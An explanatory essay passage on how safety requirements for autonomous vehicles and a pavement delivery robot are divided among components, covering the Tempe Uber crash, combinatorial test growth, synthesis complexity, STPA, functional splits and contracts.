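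Breaking down requirements came up in every interview, and 90% of the participants talked about it, partly because the researchers showed everyone a diagram linking the quality of the data to the quality of the car's behaviour. The participants didn't all agree. One described breaking requirements down in the usual way, starting from a limit of one collision in a billion hours. Another rejected that approach because it would be "impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements".

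Both could be right about different parts of the car. Habibullah and colleagues conclude that traditional methods work down to a certain level, though with difficulty, and are particularly hard to extend to the machine-learning components. One participant could work out roughly how accurate a function had to be, but not how precisely people had to label the training pictures to achieve that. Another warned that small errors in sensors, data or labels might ruin the whole system's performance instead of making it slightly worse. If so, dividing up an error budget is unreliable, because it depends on small overruns having small effects.

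Some participants suggested ways around the problem. One described using several sensors and algorithms in parallel, so that they would be very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. Like the argument for two elevator channels, this assumes that failures are independent. But fog might blind two sensors at once, and two algorithms trained on the same pictures might both miss a person with an unusual outline. Another participant expected to start with rough requirements and use road tests to discover how the car should behave. That seems sensible, but the team then needs new tests to check the result, because the original ones shaped the requirements.

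Requirements also go out of date. Saeeda and Abraham interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers between March and June 2025 for *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026). They report that a small change in a laser scanner's precision can affect requirements at several levels, and that retraining the software can leave the documents describing behaviour the car no longer has. Teams that postpone these updates build up a backlog, much as they do when they postpone software repairs.

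Neither study shows how common these difficulties are. Both samples are small and come largely from the Swedish car industry, and the companies in the first study did not let participants reveal their numerical targets. Although the studies have different dates, researchers in Gothenburg led both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

### One collision, five explanations

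In conventional flow-down, engineers can trace a failed test through the recorded links to the part responsible. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, a short paper from a US defence research institute, explains why this is harder when the system makes decisions. If an autonomous vehicle drives into a tree, there are at least five possible reasons:

- It did not see the tree.
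- It saw something but did not recognise it as a tree.
- It recognised the tree but did not treat trees as impassable.
- It treated the tree as impassable but planned a bad path around it.
- It chose to hit the tree to avoid something worse.

The dent is the same in every case, but depending on the cause, the vehicle might need a better camera, more training pictures, a correction to its model of the world, or a new path planner. In the last case, it might need no repair, and a requirement never to hit trees would be the mistake. Tate therefore wants testers to record what happens inside the system as well as what it does.

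*The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018), an earlier paper from the same institute, says that without such records, diagnosis is "slow at best and impossible at worst". Even the records may not be enough, because with machine learning they consist largely of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation without further work.

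A successful test can mislead in the same way. Suppose the delivery robot stops in front of a tree because its software mistook the trunk for a person. The robot passes the test, but it might drive into a fallen branch. Tate argues that a certifying body can trust a system in untested situations only if the system consistently acts for the right reasons, and passing a list of tests does not establish that.

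### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no pedestrian crossing. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with a human operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

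The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would travel along it. None of these predictions included her walking across the car's path.

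The system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and even then it did not brake hard. Uber had programmed it to wait one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. This was the same conflict as in the bin-bag example, but at 43 miles per hour. After that second, the system would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could not prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

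The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. A requirement to detect obstacles at 100 metres would have passed that night, and NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 3.5 seconds of the first detection would have stopped in time. The gap was in the design, which NTSB said "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to people who were away from a crossing.

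The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it while the self-driving system was in control because it had not found a way to run both. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and nothing determined which command the brakes should follow if the systems sent conflicting ones. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

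The probable cause the NTSB named was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, not the design. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of risks among the contributing factors. Uber also had reason to expect people to cross away from the crossings. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally encountered such people, and their training covered it. As with the false signals on the Mars Polar Lander, people in the organisation knew about the hazard, but the software did not account for it. The crash is therefore poor evidence that nobody can anticipate the important cases.

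The Uber crash is better evidence that adding one requirement may not be enough. After the crash, Uber changed the software to allow for jaywalkers, but that change alone might not have saved the woman, because the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber also had to make the software keep an object's history when its label changed. Without the bicycle, the system might have classified her as a pedestrian and predicted her path from her movement, even away from a crossing. If she had been on a crossing, the system would have had a reason to expect her to cross, but only if it had classified her as a pedestrian.

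## How fast the number of cases grows

What the robot should do depends on the circumstances, so its designers' work grows with the number of possible circumstances. The table below lists ten factors that matter on a pavement, with only a few levels for each.

| Factor | Levels | Number of levels | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | dry, rain, snow, fog | 4 | 4 |
| Light | day, dusk, night | 3 | 12 |
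| Path type | wide pavement, narrow pavement, driveway, crossing | 4 | 48 |
| Kind of road user nearby | adult, child, wheelchair user, cyclist, vehicle | 5 | 240 |
| That user's movement | still, approaching, moving away, cutting across | 4 | 960 |
| Hidden from view | yes, no | 2 | 1,920 |
| Signal state | green, red, out of order, no signal | 4 | 7,680 |
| Load | empty, full | 2 | 15,360 |
| Robot's own faults | none, dirty lens, weak brakes | 3 | 46,080 |
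| Link to a remote operator | working, lost | 2 | 92,160 |

A single computer that spent one minute simulating each combination would finish all 92,160 in 64 days. A team testing on a real pavement would have to wait for snow and might manage ten tests a day, so the same combinations would take about 25 years.

Some rows make no sense. If signals matter only at crossings, only 7 of the 16 pairs of path type and signal state are worth keeping, and the total drops to 40,320. But adding one more yes-or-no factor, such as whether there are wet leaves, doubles the total to 80,640.

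The list is also much too short. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) collected the factors they had found relevant to validating self-driving vehicles and warned that any such list is unlikely to be complete. Their list includes street festivals, funeral processions, draft animals and low-flying aircraft, while the robot's table has five kinds of road user.

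Pavements also often have more than one person on them. Adding a second road user, who can be one of five kinds and make one of four movements, multiplies the total by 20, to 1,843,200, even without counting whether that person is hidden. Adding a third in the same way brings the total to about 37 million.

### Several moments in a row

A delivery is a sequence of situations, and the right action in one can depend on what happened just before it. If a scenario consists of three successive situations and each can be any row of the table, there are 92,160³ scenarios, or about 7.8 × 10¹⁴. At one simulated minute each, running them all would take about 1.5 billion years of simulated time.

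That figure is misleading, because most of these scenarios are unrealistic. In many of them, snow turns to fog and then to dry weather within a minute, while an adult turns into a cyclist. The number is much smaller if only the person's movement, the person's visibility and the signal can change during a scenario. Those three factors have 32 combinations of settings, and the other seven have 2,880. With three situations per scenario, that gives 2,880 × 32³, or about 94 million scenarios, which a thousand computers could run in 66 days.

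The growth is still exponential because each additional situation multiplies the total by 32. With six situations there are about 3 trillion scenarios, and the thousand computers would need nearly 6,000 years to run them.

The robot's memory adds more cases. In Tempe, for example, the Uber software's prediction depended on the latest label it had given the woman. A state is a complete description of a system at one moment, including what it remembers. Engineers call the rapid growth in the number of states "state-space explosion".

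### What the defence papers claim about size

The Department of Defense strategy of 2015 puts state-space explosion first among the challenges of testing autonomous systems. According to the strategy, the space of possible decisions grows exponentially as conditions, factors and interactions increase, and nobody can search or test all of it. People also make the space larger, because they react to the machine and the machine then reacts to them. The bus driver and the robot in Tallinn might have reacted to each other this way if the robot had noticed the bus.

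The Department of Defense guidebook of 2025 lists ten factors for the weather alone, including humidity, wind and the angle of the sun. With three levels each, those ten would give 59,049 combinations. After adding terrain, bystanders, adversaries and teammates, the guidebook estimates that a system could easily face "billions to trillions of combinations". It doesn't show a calculation, but the estimate is believable, since the robot's much cruder table reaches 3 trillion with six situations in a row.

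The same guidebook says that faster-than-real-time simulation on high-performance computers can examine the software over "trillions of scenarios", so a team with enough computers might be able to run every case on a list of that length. The results would be only as good as the simulator's models of things such as fog and pedestrians.

A stronger claim comes from Tate's research institute. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) write that there are too many combinations to test "even a representative sample". The number of combinations alone wouldn't prevent representative sampling, since a random poll of a thousand people is about as accurate for a country of 300 million as for a city of one million. But they also give a better reason, that testers probably don't know how often each combination occurs in use and so can't sample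 them in the right proportions. A delivery company could estimate some of the proportions from its records of earlier trips, but it would have trouble with rare events, which matter most for safety, and with any city where it had not yet operated.

### Too many answers to write down

"Combinatorially hard" can mean several things here, and each has a different remedy. The plainest meaning is that a complete list of correct actions would be too long. For *n* yes-or-no conditions, the list has 2ⁿ rows:

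| Conditions | Rows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion |

An engineer who filled in one row per second without stopping would take 34 years to finish the list for 30 conditions. A 31st condition would add another 34 years.

Engineers write requirements as rules instead of specifying each row separately, and a single rule can cover many rows. For example, "Wait at a red signal" determines the answer for 5,760 rows of the robot's table, assuming that nothing else in those rows changes it.

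### Too many ways for rules to collide

A set of rules is shorter than a list of cases, but more than one rule can apply at once. If the robot has 20 rules, a reviewer has to check 190 pairs to find out whether any two conflict, which takes about 32 hours at ten minutes a pair.

Checking the rules in pairs isn't enough, because three rules can conflict even when any two of them are compatible. Suppose that on the 2-metre pavement from earlier, where someone is waiting for a bus, the only other route is the road. The robot has three rules: keep a metre from people, stay off the road, and arrive no more than five minutes late. If it waits, it obeys the rules about people and the road. If it takes the road, it obeys the rules about people and lateness. If it squeezes past, it obeys the rules about the road and lateness. But if the person stays for long enough, the robot can't obey all three.

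Twenty rules can form 1,140 groups of three and 1,048,576 subsets of all sizes. Reviewing every subset at ten minutes each would take about 20 years of nonstop work. The Department of Defense strategy similarly warns that interactions between "seemingly insignificant factors" can produce behaviour that nobody intended.

Engineers usually deal with conflicts between requirements by adding exceptions, but exceptions can conflict too. For example, a robot may be required to keep a metre from people, except when it is on a crossing and has to get past someone at the kerb to leave the road. That exception is unsafe if the person at the kerb is a toddler who might step backwards. But if a bus is coming, staying on the crossing may be worse.

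Ranking the rules by importance settles every conflict between them only if, for any two rules, the same one should always win. Which rule should win can depend on a third fact, as it does with the toddler and the bus.

Many of the subsets can never arise. For example, the rules for a crossing don't apply at the customer's door. If the 20 rules fell into four groups of five, and rules from different groups never applied together, there would be only about 128 subsets to review. The engineers have to check whether the groups are separate, since a customer's front door may open straight onto a driveway.

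### Too much computation to find the answer

A computer might be able to work out the correct behaviour from the high-level requirement, so that nobody has to write the rules. Computer scientists call this synthesis. The engineer writes a specification in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The computer either produces a program that meets the specification however its environment behaves, or reports that no such program exists.

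Sometimes no program can meet a requirement, and the robot's requirement shows why. Suppose the robot must always stay at least a metre from people and must eventually reach the door. If somebody can stand in the doorway forever, no program can guarantee both. *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications* (Pnueli, 2006) gives a similar example, in which a device shares one resource between two clients. The device can't guarantee that it will serve both unless each client has to release the resource after using it. The robot's engineers would likewise have to add an assumption, perhaps that people in doorways eventually move.

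In 1989, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed that synthesis from linear temporal logic, the standard form of temporal logic, takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. For a specification of length *n*, the time grows roughly as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. That number is 256 for *n* = 3, about 4.3 billion for *n* = 5, and 39 digits long for *n* = 7.

Pnueli explains where the two exponentials come from. The computer first turns the specification into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a sequence of events and accepts or rejects it. This automaton may need a separate state for each set of promises not yet kept, and *n* promises can form 2ⁿ sets. The automaton can also guess later events, which a real robot can't do. To remove the guessing, the computer has to track every set of states the automaton might be in, which adds the second exponential.

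Double exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, so a faster computer or a better general method would not remove it. Pnueli recalls that this result discouraged research on synthesis for a long time. But it applies to the hardest specifications, and many useful ones are much easier. For a specification that only requires that something bad never happen, the time grows in proportion to the number of states. However, a switched-off robot would meet most specifications of that kind, so they rarely require the robot to do anything useful.

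Specifications with goals can be manageable too. In *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011) studied specifications of the form "if these assumptions keep coming true, these goals must keep coming true". The robot's requirement fits that form fairly well, with people moving out of doorways as the assumption and deliveries as the goal. For a given number of assumptions and goals, the number of computing steps their method needs grows at most with the square of the number of states. If the robot's 92,160 combinations were the states, the square would be about 8.5 billion, and a second road user would multiply it by 400. Bloem and colleagues point out that the number of states can grow exponentially, so their method removes only some of the difficulty. In *Efficient Reactive Synthesis*, Ye and Ruess (2024) found another restricted language, suited to embedded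 control systems. For specifications in this language, the time a computer needs to decide whether a suitable program exists grows with the cube of the specification's size.

Recent results suggest that even unrestricted specifications are often easier to handle than the theorem's worst case. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) describes a test on the 1,586 problems of an annual synthesis competition. GPT-5.5, an AI model from OpenAI, proposed a circuit for each problem, or a proof that none existed, and a separate program checked the proposal exhaustively. If the check failed, the model received the counterexample and could try again, up to twice. It solved 1,467 problems, or 92%, against 1,297 for the winning conventional tool. These competition problems come with complete formal specifications, which the robot's designers don't have, but the experiment is still good evidence that the worst case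 need not be typical.

Testers who receive a finished robot also have an easier task than synthesis, because checking a given program is usually easier than finding one. The theorem applies more directly to designers, who have to work out what the robot should do.

### Dividing the answer among the parts

Flow-down also divides the work among components, and the theory for this step is less encouraging. In *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, Pnueli and Rosner (1990) studied how to automatically find a program for each processor in a system with fixed connections, so that together the programs meet a specification for the whole system. They proved this problem undecidable, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

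Two processors are enough to make the problem undecidable, if each receives a different input and neither can communicate with the other. In *Uniform Distributed Synthesis*, Finkbeiner and Schewe later showed that the problem is undecidable for a given set of connections exactly when there is an information fork, meaning that two of the components receive information from outside and neither can fully determine what the other has received. When there is no fork, an algorithm exists, though it may be impractically slow.

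Suppose one computer on the robot receives the camera image and steers, while another senses whether the wheels are slipping and controls the brakes. Neither can deduce the other's input, so the robot has an information fork. If engineers send the camera signal to both computers, the brake computer has all the information that the steering computer has, and the fork disappears. Sharing information therefore makes the safety requirement easier to divide, but it adds connections between parts that engineers might have preferred to keep separate.

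Sharing is harder over an unreliable link, such as the one between the robot and a computer at its control centre. In *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries*, Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied two programs that send each other everything they know in every round, where at least one of the two messages always arrives. Their computer-checked proof shows that the problem is undecidable even then, because a sender may not know whether its latest message got through. They also showed that, for a broad class of rules about which messages can get lost, an algorithm for the problem exists exactly when the two programs can keep reaching agreement within a fixed time.

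Undecidability means that no single method works for every specification, but the robot's engineers need a solution for only one. Namjoshi, Thakkar and Trefler point out that a computer can list possible programs and check each in turn. This search will eventually find a solution if one exists, but may never end if none does. The robot's computers also have limited memory, so only finitely many programs could fit on them. That makes the problem decidable in principle, but hardly easier in practice. Namjoshi and colleagues estimate that a component with *k* states has about 2 to the power of *k*² possible sets of transitions between them, which is about 10³⁰ for only ten states.

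These theorems are about programs, whereas flow-down produces requirements. The tasks are close enough for the comparison to be useful, because a complete set of requirements that each team could meet would lead to programs that worked together. Engineers can't get around the theorems through ingenuity, but they can choose an architecture and a specification that make the problem easy.

### When the table collapses

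All these large numbers come from assuming that any factor might change the effect of any other, which isn't true in much of engineering. Sparrow and colleagues say that anti-lock brakes and smart cruise control generally pose no new problem for testers, because they make simple decisions from a few inputs. The delivery robot's own brake controller is probably in the same class.

Testers can shrink the table by considering one function at a time. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats the operational design domain as the product of all its factors. For each function, testers then keep only the region where it is relevant and the factors that influence it. Reading a signal, for example, is relevant only at the crossings, which take up 23,040 rows of the robot's table. If only the weather, the light, the signal and the robot's faults influence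 the reading, 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 144 cases remain.

Independence between factors reduces the number of cases even more. Suppose weather, light, path type, signal and faults determined the robot's speed, the other five factors determined its steering, and neither decision affected the other. The first group has 576 combinations and the second has 160. Engineers could study the groups separately, so they would add these numbers instead of multiplying them, and have 736 cases instead of 92,160. On real pavements the factors don't separate so neatly, since a child behind a parked van should affect both speed and steering.

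Testing the hardest case can sometimes cover the easier ones too. If a fully loaded robot takes longer to stop than an empty one and is otherwise the same, a test of stopping distance with a full load covers both. This approach is less reliable for the camera, because more light usually helps it but a low sun shining into the lens doesn't.

A single safe action can cover a large part of the table too. On a pavement, stopping is usually safe whatever the weather, the signal or the state of the operator link. Wide and narrow pavements make up half the rows, so this one rule provides a fallback for 46,080 rows. The rule still has exceptions, such as when a robot stopped on a narrow pavement could force a wheelchair user into the road.

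### When it does not

Stopping is not a safe fallback when the robot is halfway across a road. The table leaves out the robot's position on the crossing, so two situations that need opposite actions can share a row.

When someone is standing at the far kerb, the robot's choice depends on the signal, who is at the kerb and how that person is moving, whether anyone is hidden, whether a vehicle is coming, the grip of the surface, any fault in its brakes, and whether an operator can help. Leaving out light and load and fixing the path type reduces the table for two road users from 1,843,200 rows to 76,800, which is still far more than anyone could judge one by one.

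A short requirement can also lead to a long list of tests. In *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) proved that a formula of fixed length can describe 2ⁿ different scenarios of length *n*. For example, "At each second, the pedestrian may step forward or stand still" allows about a billion sequences over 30 seconds. A tester still has to choose which ones to run, and Neurohr and colleagues note that generating examples can be harder from a compact description than from a plain list of parameter ranges.

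A simple rule for the right action can also hide how complex the machine's behavior is. In Tallinn, the red signal alone meant that the robot should wait, but according to Starship, how the robot read that signal depended on its surroundings. A team that cut its tests to match the simple rule would have assumed that the software was just as simple.

Adding two yes-or-no factors, one for an illuminated advertisement and one for confusingly aligned signals, would have increased the 144 signal-reading cases to only 576. A simulator could run these in less than ten hours at a minute each, so the Tallinn accident isn't good evidence that the number of cases was too large.

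Engineers can make some of these reductions safer through design. If the signal-reading software never receives information about the load, the load can't influence it directly. A full load might still tilt the robot and change the camera's view, so the engineers would have to rule that out before dropping load from their tests.

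## Ways to split the requirement: by hazard, by function and by contract

The delivery robot's designers can't list every case, but they still have to divide the requirement. They can divide it by hazard (the dangerous situations the robot could get into), by function (such as seeing and braking), or by contract (what each part may expect of the others). Each method exposes some gaps and hides others.

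### By hazard

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the harm and works back to its causes. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it because she thinks engineers can't establish safety by examining parts one at a time. *System safety engineering* (2014), a discussion of her book *Engineering a Safer World*, quotes her claim that "Safety is a system property, not a component property".

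The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of rental cars on ferries in Washington state. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The devices, cars and ferries all worked as intended, but the ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the cars were stuck aboard until enough tow trucks arrived.

According to Leveson and Thomas, engineers can analyse parts separately and combine the results only if the parts operate independently, they behave the same alone as together, there are no feedback loops, and engineers can study the interactions in pairs. Older electromechanical systems come close enough to meeting these conditions. The delivery robot doesn't, because it has a feedback loop in which its speed affects how far ahead it needs to see and what it sees affects its speed. Its rules about people,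 the road and lateness also conflicted only when all three were combined, so studying them in pairs would have missed the conflict.

An STPA team first lists the losses that stakeholders want to avoid. These can include a failed mission as well as an injury, so the robot's team can list both "the parcel is late" and "someone is hurt". A switched-off robot would then fail the analysis because its parcel would be late.

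The team next lists hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. Turning each hazard around gives a constraint:

| Hazard | Possible losses | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is moving towards a person who is nearer than its stopping distance | Injury | Stay at least the stopping distance from anyone in the robot's path |
| The robot is in the way of traffic that has priority | Injury, damage, late parcel | Stay out of the way of traffic that has priority |
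| The robot leaves people too little room to get past | Injury | Leave people room to get past |
| The robot is too far from the address to arrive on time | Late parcel | Stay near enough to the address to arrive on time |

Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. They also tell analysts not to use the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the hazards should define what "unsafe" means. The list stays short because it describes the robot's state, not the circumstances that led to it. Wet leaves, for example, change the stopping distance but don't add a hazard. The constraint about priority covers the Tallinn accident without mentioning advertisements. The constraint about stopping distance also lets a customer walk up to the lid, because a stationary robot's stopping distance is zero.

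The team then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. In the robot, planning software sends commands to the motors and brakes and receives information from the cameras and wheels. A remote operator can overrule the software. Thomas (2024) explains that a controller acts on its model of the thing it controls, so an error in that model can produce a dangerous command even if nothing has broken.

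Analysts go through the commands one by one and look for ways each could lead to a hazard. For the command to drive across a road, they might find these:

- If the software doesn't give the command, the robot stays at the kerb and blocks a wheelchair user who is trying to leave the road.
- If it gives the command on a red signal, the robot gets in the way of traffic.
- If it gives the command late in the green phase, the robot is still in the road when the signal changes.
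- If it ends the command too soon, the robot stops halfway across.

Stopping would usually be harmless on the pavement, so STPA analysts always record the circumstances along with the command.

Finally, the analysts look for causes. For the Mars Polar Lander, Thomas traces the command to shut down the engines to a false signal from the legs, because of which the computer had wrongly registered a landing. Leveson and Thomas add that the software wasn't supposed to be running at that time, but its engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor.

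For the robot, the analysts would ask why the software might classify a red signal as green. It might have read the signal for vehicles, classified an advertisement as a green light, or used an old picture. They would also consider correct commands that have no effect, such as a command to wait when the robot then slides off an icy kerb. Each cause can become a lower-level requirement or a test.

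Leveson and Thomas say that in many comparisons STPA found every cause that older methods found, and others as well, at a much lower cost. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. These results are strong if they hold up, but Leveson and Thomas are promoting their own method, and they refer readers to workshop presentations for the details.

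The search for causes also still depends on the analysts. Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, partly because beginners get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. Even with a good procedure, an analyst still has to think of causes such as the advertisement.

STPA also leaves out how often anything happens. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people don't fail at random in the way failure probabilities require. They may be right, but then an STPA team can't show that the robot will injure at most one person per million deliveries. Somebody still has to decide how much risk to accept in order to deliver, because a team that always ranked injury above lateness would never send the robot out. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, make the same point about spacecraft, which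 nobody would launch if safety always came first.

### By function

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a research centre at the University of York, publishes guidance that divides a robot into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, plus any supporting infrastructure. Under Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.2.1 Defining requirements for SUDA elements*, engineers work out what each of these must achieve for the whole robot to meet its safety requirements. For the delivery robot, the result might begin like this:

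- Sensing: the cameras shall produce a clear picture of everything up to 15 metres ahead.
- Understanding: the software shall find every person in the picture and predict where they are going.
- Deciding: the planner shall choose a path and speed that keep the robot clear of those people.
- Acting: the motors and brakes shall follow the chosen path and speed.

This split suits the way companies work, because usually different teams choose the cameras and design the brakes. It also helps investigators locate failures. In the Tempe crash, for example, the sensors detected the woman in time, and the problems began when the software had to classify her and predict her path.

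But dividing the robot by function doesn't get rid of the circumstances. The York guidance tells engineers to consider the operating scenarios and the assumptions about the environment, such as whether a function has to work at night or in heavy rain. So each team has its own table of combinations. Some of these tables are short, because the load hardly affects the camera and the signal doesn't affect the brakes. The planner's is the longest, since nearly everything can affect what the robot should do.

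*The Safety of Autonomy*, an article from the same university, calls deciding the most fundamental safety challenge, because the machine must fill in the details of a partly defined goal without a human understanding of the world. The requirement "Choose a path and speed that keep the robot clear of people" is hardly more testable than the designers' original one.

Engineers also have to show that the requirements on the parts are sufficient, because a functional split is useful as evidence of safety only if those requirements together cover the original one. The York guidance includes this as an objective, but in 2024 the practical advice under the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.2.2.6 Validation of requirements on components* read only "To be determined". The Centre may have added advice since then.

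### A number for a learned component

The understanding function usually relies on machine learning, and its developers need a target they can measure on labelled pictures. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) derives such a target for a car that keeps itself in its lane on a US highway at 31 metres per second.

They began with the whole car, which must stay within a safe area of the road and may fail less than once in 100 million hours. From this they derived a requirement on perception. The car's estimate of its sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 camera frames in a row. They then turned this into requirements on the software that detects lane markings:

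- At least 88.9% of its classifications must be correct.
- It must find more than 91% of the real markings, a measure known as recall.
- More than 99.5% of the markings it reports must be real, a measure known as precision.

A developer can check all three percentages on a laptop, but nobody could drive a test car for 100 million hours. The hard part is getting from 143 frames to a percentage. Shahbeigi and colleagues wanted the probability of 143 bad frames in a row to be below 6 in 10 billion. If each frame failed independently, a detector that was wrong 86% of the time would meet that limit, because 0.86 multiplied by itself 143 times is about 4 in 10 billion. But if one bad frame always led to 142 more, the detector would have to be wrong on fewer than 6 frames in 10 billion.

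The right figure lies somewhere in that range and depends on how much one failure raises the chance of another. Successive frames look nearly the same, so a detector that misses a worn marking once will probably miss it again. Shahbeigi and colleagues assumed that the failure probability grows by a factor of 1.05 from frame to frame, which gave a required accuracy of 97.3%. This can only be a rough model, because a probability that starts at 2.7% and grows at that rate passes 100% after about 75 frames. They chose 88.9% instead, citing other safeguards in the car and the results of offline tests, and left the full derivations to a later paper.

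The accuracy requirement is therefore testable, but its connection to the car's safety depends largely on an assumption about worn paint and similar faults. Shahbeigi and colleagues acknowledge that no percentage accounts for a blind spot that makes the detector fail every time. Developers have to find and remove such blind spots.

The survey by Shahbeigi and Hawkins describes other ways to write requirements for learned components. One is to use people as the standard, so that the software must recognise an object in a distorted picture if a human driver still can. Another is to specify only part of a concept, for example by describing a pedestrian as a jointed figure with limbs that move in certain ways. Both would give testers something to check but, like a percentage target, neither accounts for how dangerous each mistake is.

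### By contract

A requirement on one part often holds only if something else is true. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a paper on requirements for machine learning, uses a formula that Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson introduced for this:

*D*, *S* ⊨ *R*

*D* stands for the assumptions about the world, *S* for what the machine must do, and *R* for the requirement. The formula means that *R* is true whenever *D* and *S* are both true. For example, a car will stop safely at a pedestrian crossing if the crossing is visible and the car detects it and brakes. If snow covers the paint, the car can follow its specification and still drive over the crossing without stopping.

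A contract applies the same idea to each part by stating what the part may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees if that assumption holds. Engineers can use it to record the details that phrases like "maintain a safe distance" leave out. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that such phrases become precise only when someone states the context and the assumptions about the environment.

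Contracts also make it possible to prove that the parts add up. Sun, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2019), in *Correct-by-construction*, give two conditions. Suppose one part passes its output to another:

- The parts must be composable, which means that the receiving part accepts every output the sending part is allowed to produce.
- Together the parts must refine the parent contract. They must accept every input that the parent allows, and for each of those inputs they must produce only results that the parent accepts.

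Sun and colleagues proved that if both conditions hold at every level and every finished part meets its own contract, the whole system meets the top-level contract. Suppliers can revise their parts without consulting each other, as long as each revised part accepts at least the same inputs and produces no new kinds of output.

The cycle-lane robot's stopping distance, which was 5 metres on dry ground at full speed and 15 on ice, can serve as an example. The parent contract is that if a person is standing in the robot's path, on dry ground or ice, the robot will stop before it reaches them. The designers could divide it like this:

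| Part | May assume | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The lens is clean and nothing blocks the view | It reports anyone who comes within 5 metres, and whether the ground is dry or icy, within 0.3 seconds |
| Planner | The sensor's reports are correct and on time | It keeps to 5 m/s on dry ground and 2.7 m/s on ice, and orders the robot to brake within 0.2 seconds of a report |
| Brakes | The ground is level and the robot is within the planner's speed limits | They slow the robot by 5 m/s² on dry ground and 1 m/s² on ice |

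The delays add up to half a second, and the robot stops in 5 metres on either surface, just in time. But the contracts don't yet satisfy the two conditions. In fog, the sensor might report that it can't identify the surface, and the planner has no rule for that answer, so their contracts are not composable. The designers can fix this by making the planner treat an unknown surface as ice.

The contracts also don't refine the parent, because the parent covers slopes and the brakes' contract assumes level ground. On an icy 5% downhill slope, a robot travelling at 2.7 metres per second needs about 8.5 metres to stop. It would hit the person even though every part had met its contract. The sensor's contract similarly assumes a clean lens, which no part guarantees. The designers must either add a part that checks the lens or promise less in the parent contract.

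The planner also can't meet its lower speed limit as soon as dry ground turns to ice. It needs half a second to react and then has to slow from 5 to 2.7 metres per second, which together take about 4.3 metres. The sensor must therefore report ice at least that far ahead, a requirement missing from the table. Engineers may find such gaps more easily with contracts than with a plain list of functions, because each assumption in a contract must be matched by a guarantee.

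Wider margins make contracts easier to keep. Dulac and colleagues attribute much of air traffic control's safety to a design that keeps its parts from affecting each other. Controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit what happens when an aircraft passes from one to the next, and leave enough space between aircraft to correct mistakes. Similarly, if the robot could see a metre further at the same speed, its planner could be 0.2 seconds late without hurting anyone.

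A contract does not guarantee that its assumptions are true. Engineers can hold a brake supplier to a contract, but they can't control how pedestrians behave. If the parent contract assumes that people stand still, the proof does not cover a person who steps forward, and the robot's makers have to learn from observation how often that happens.

### Letting a computer choose the numbers

Designers usually choose the numbers in contracts by hand, as in the table above. Sun and colleagues automated part of this. The designer first describes the system as a set of equations that link its parts. A program then calculates the range of values each quantity could take in operation, and the contract has to allow at least that range. A second program takes the ranges suppliers say they can build and removes any values incompatible with the rest, and the contract can't go beyond what is left. A third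 program picks a range between these two limits so that suppliers on both sides of an interface have some freedom.

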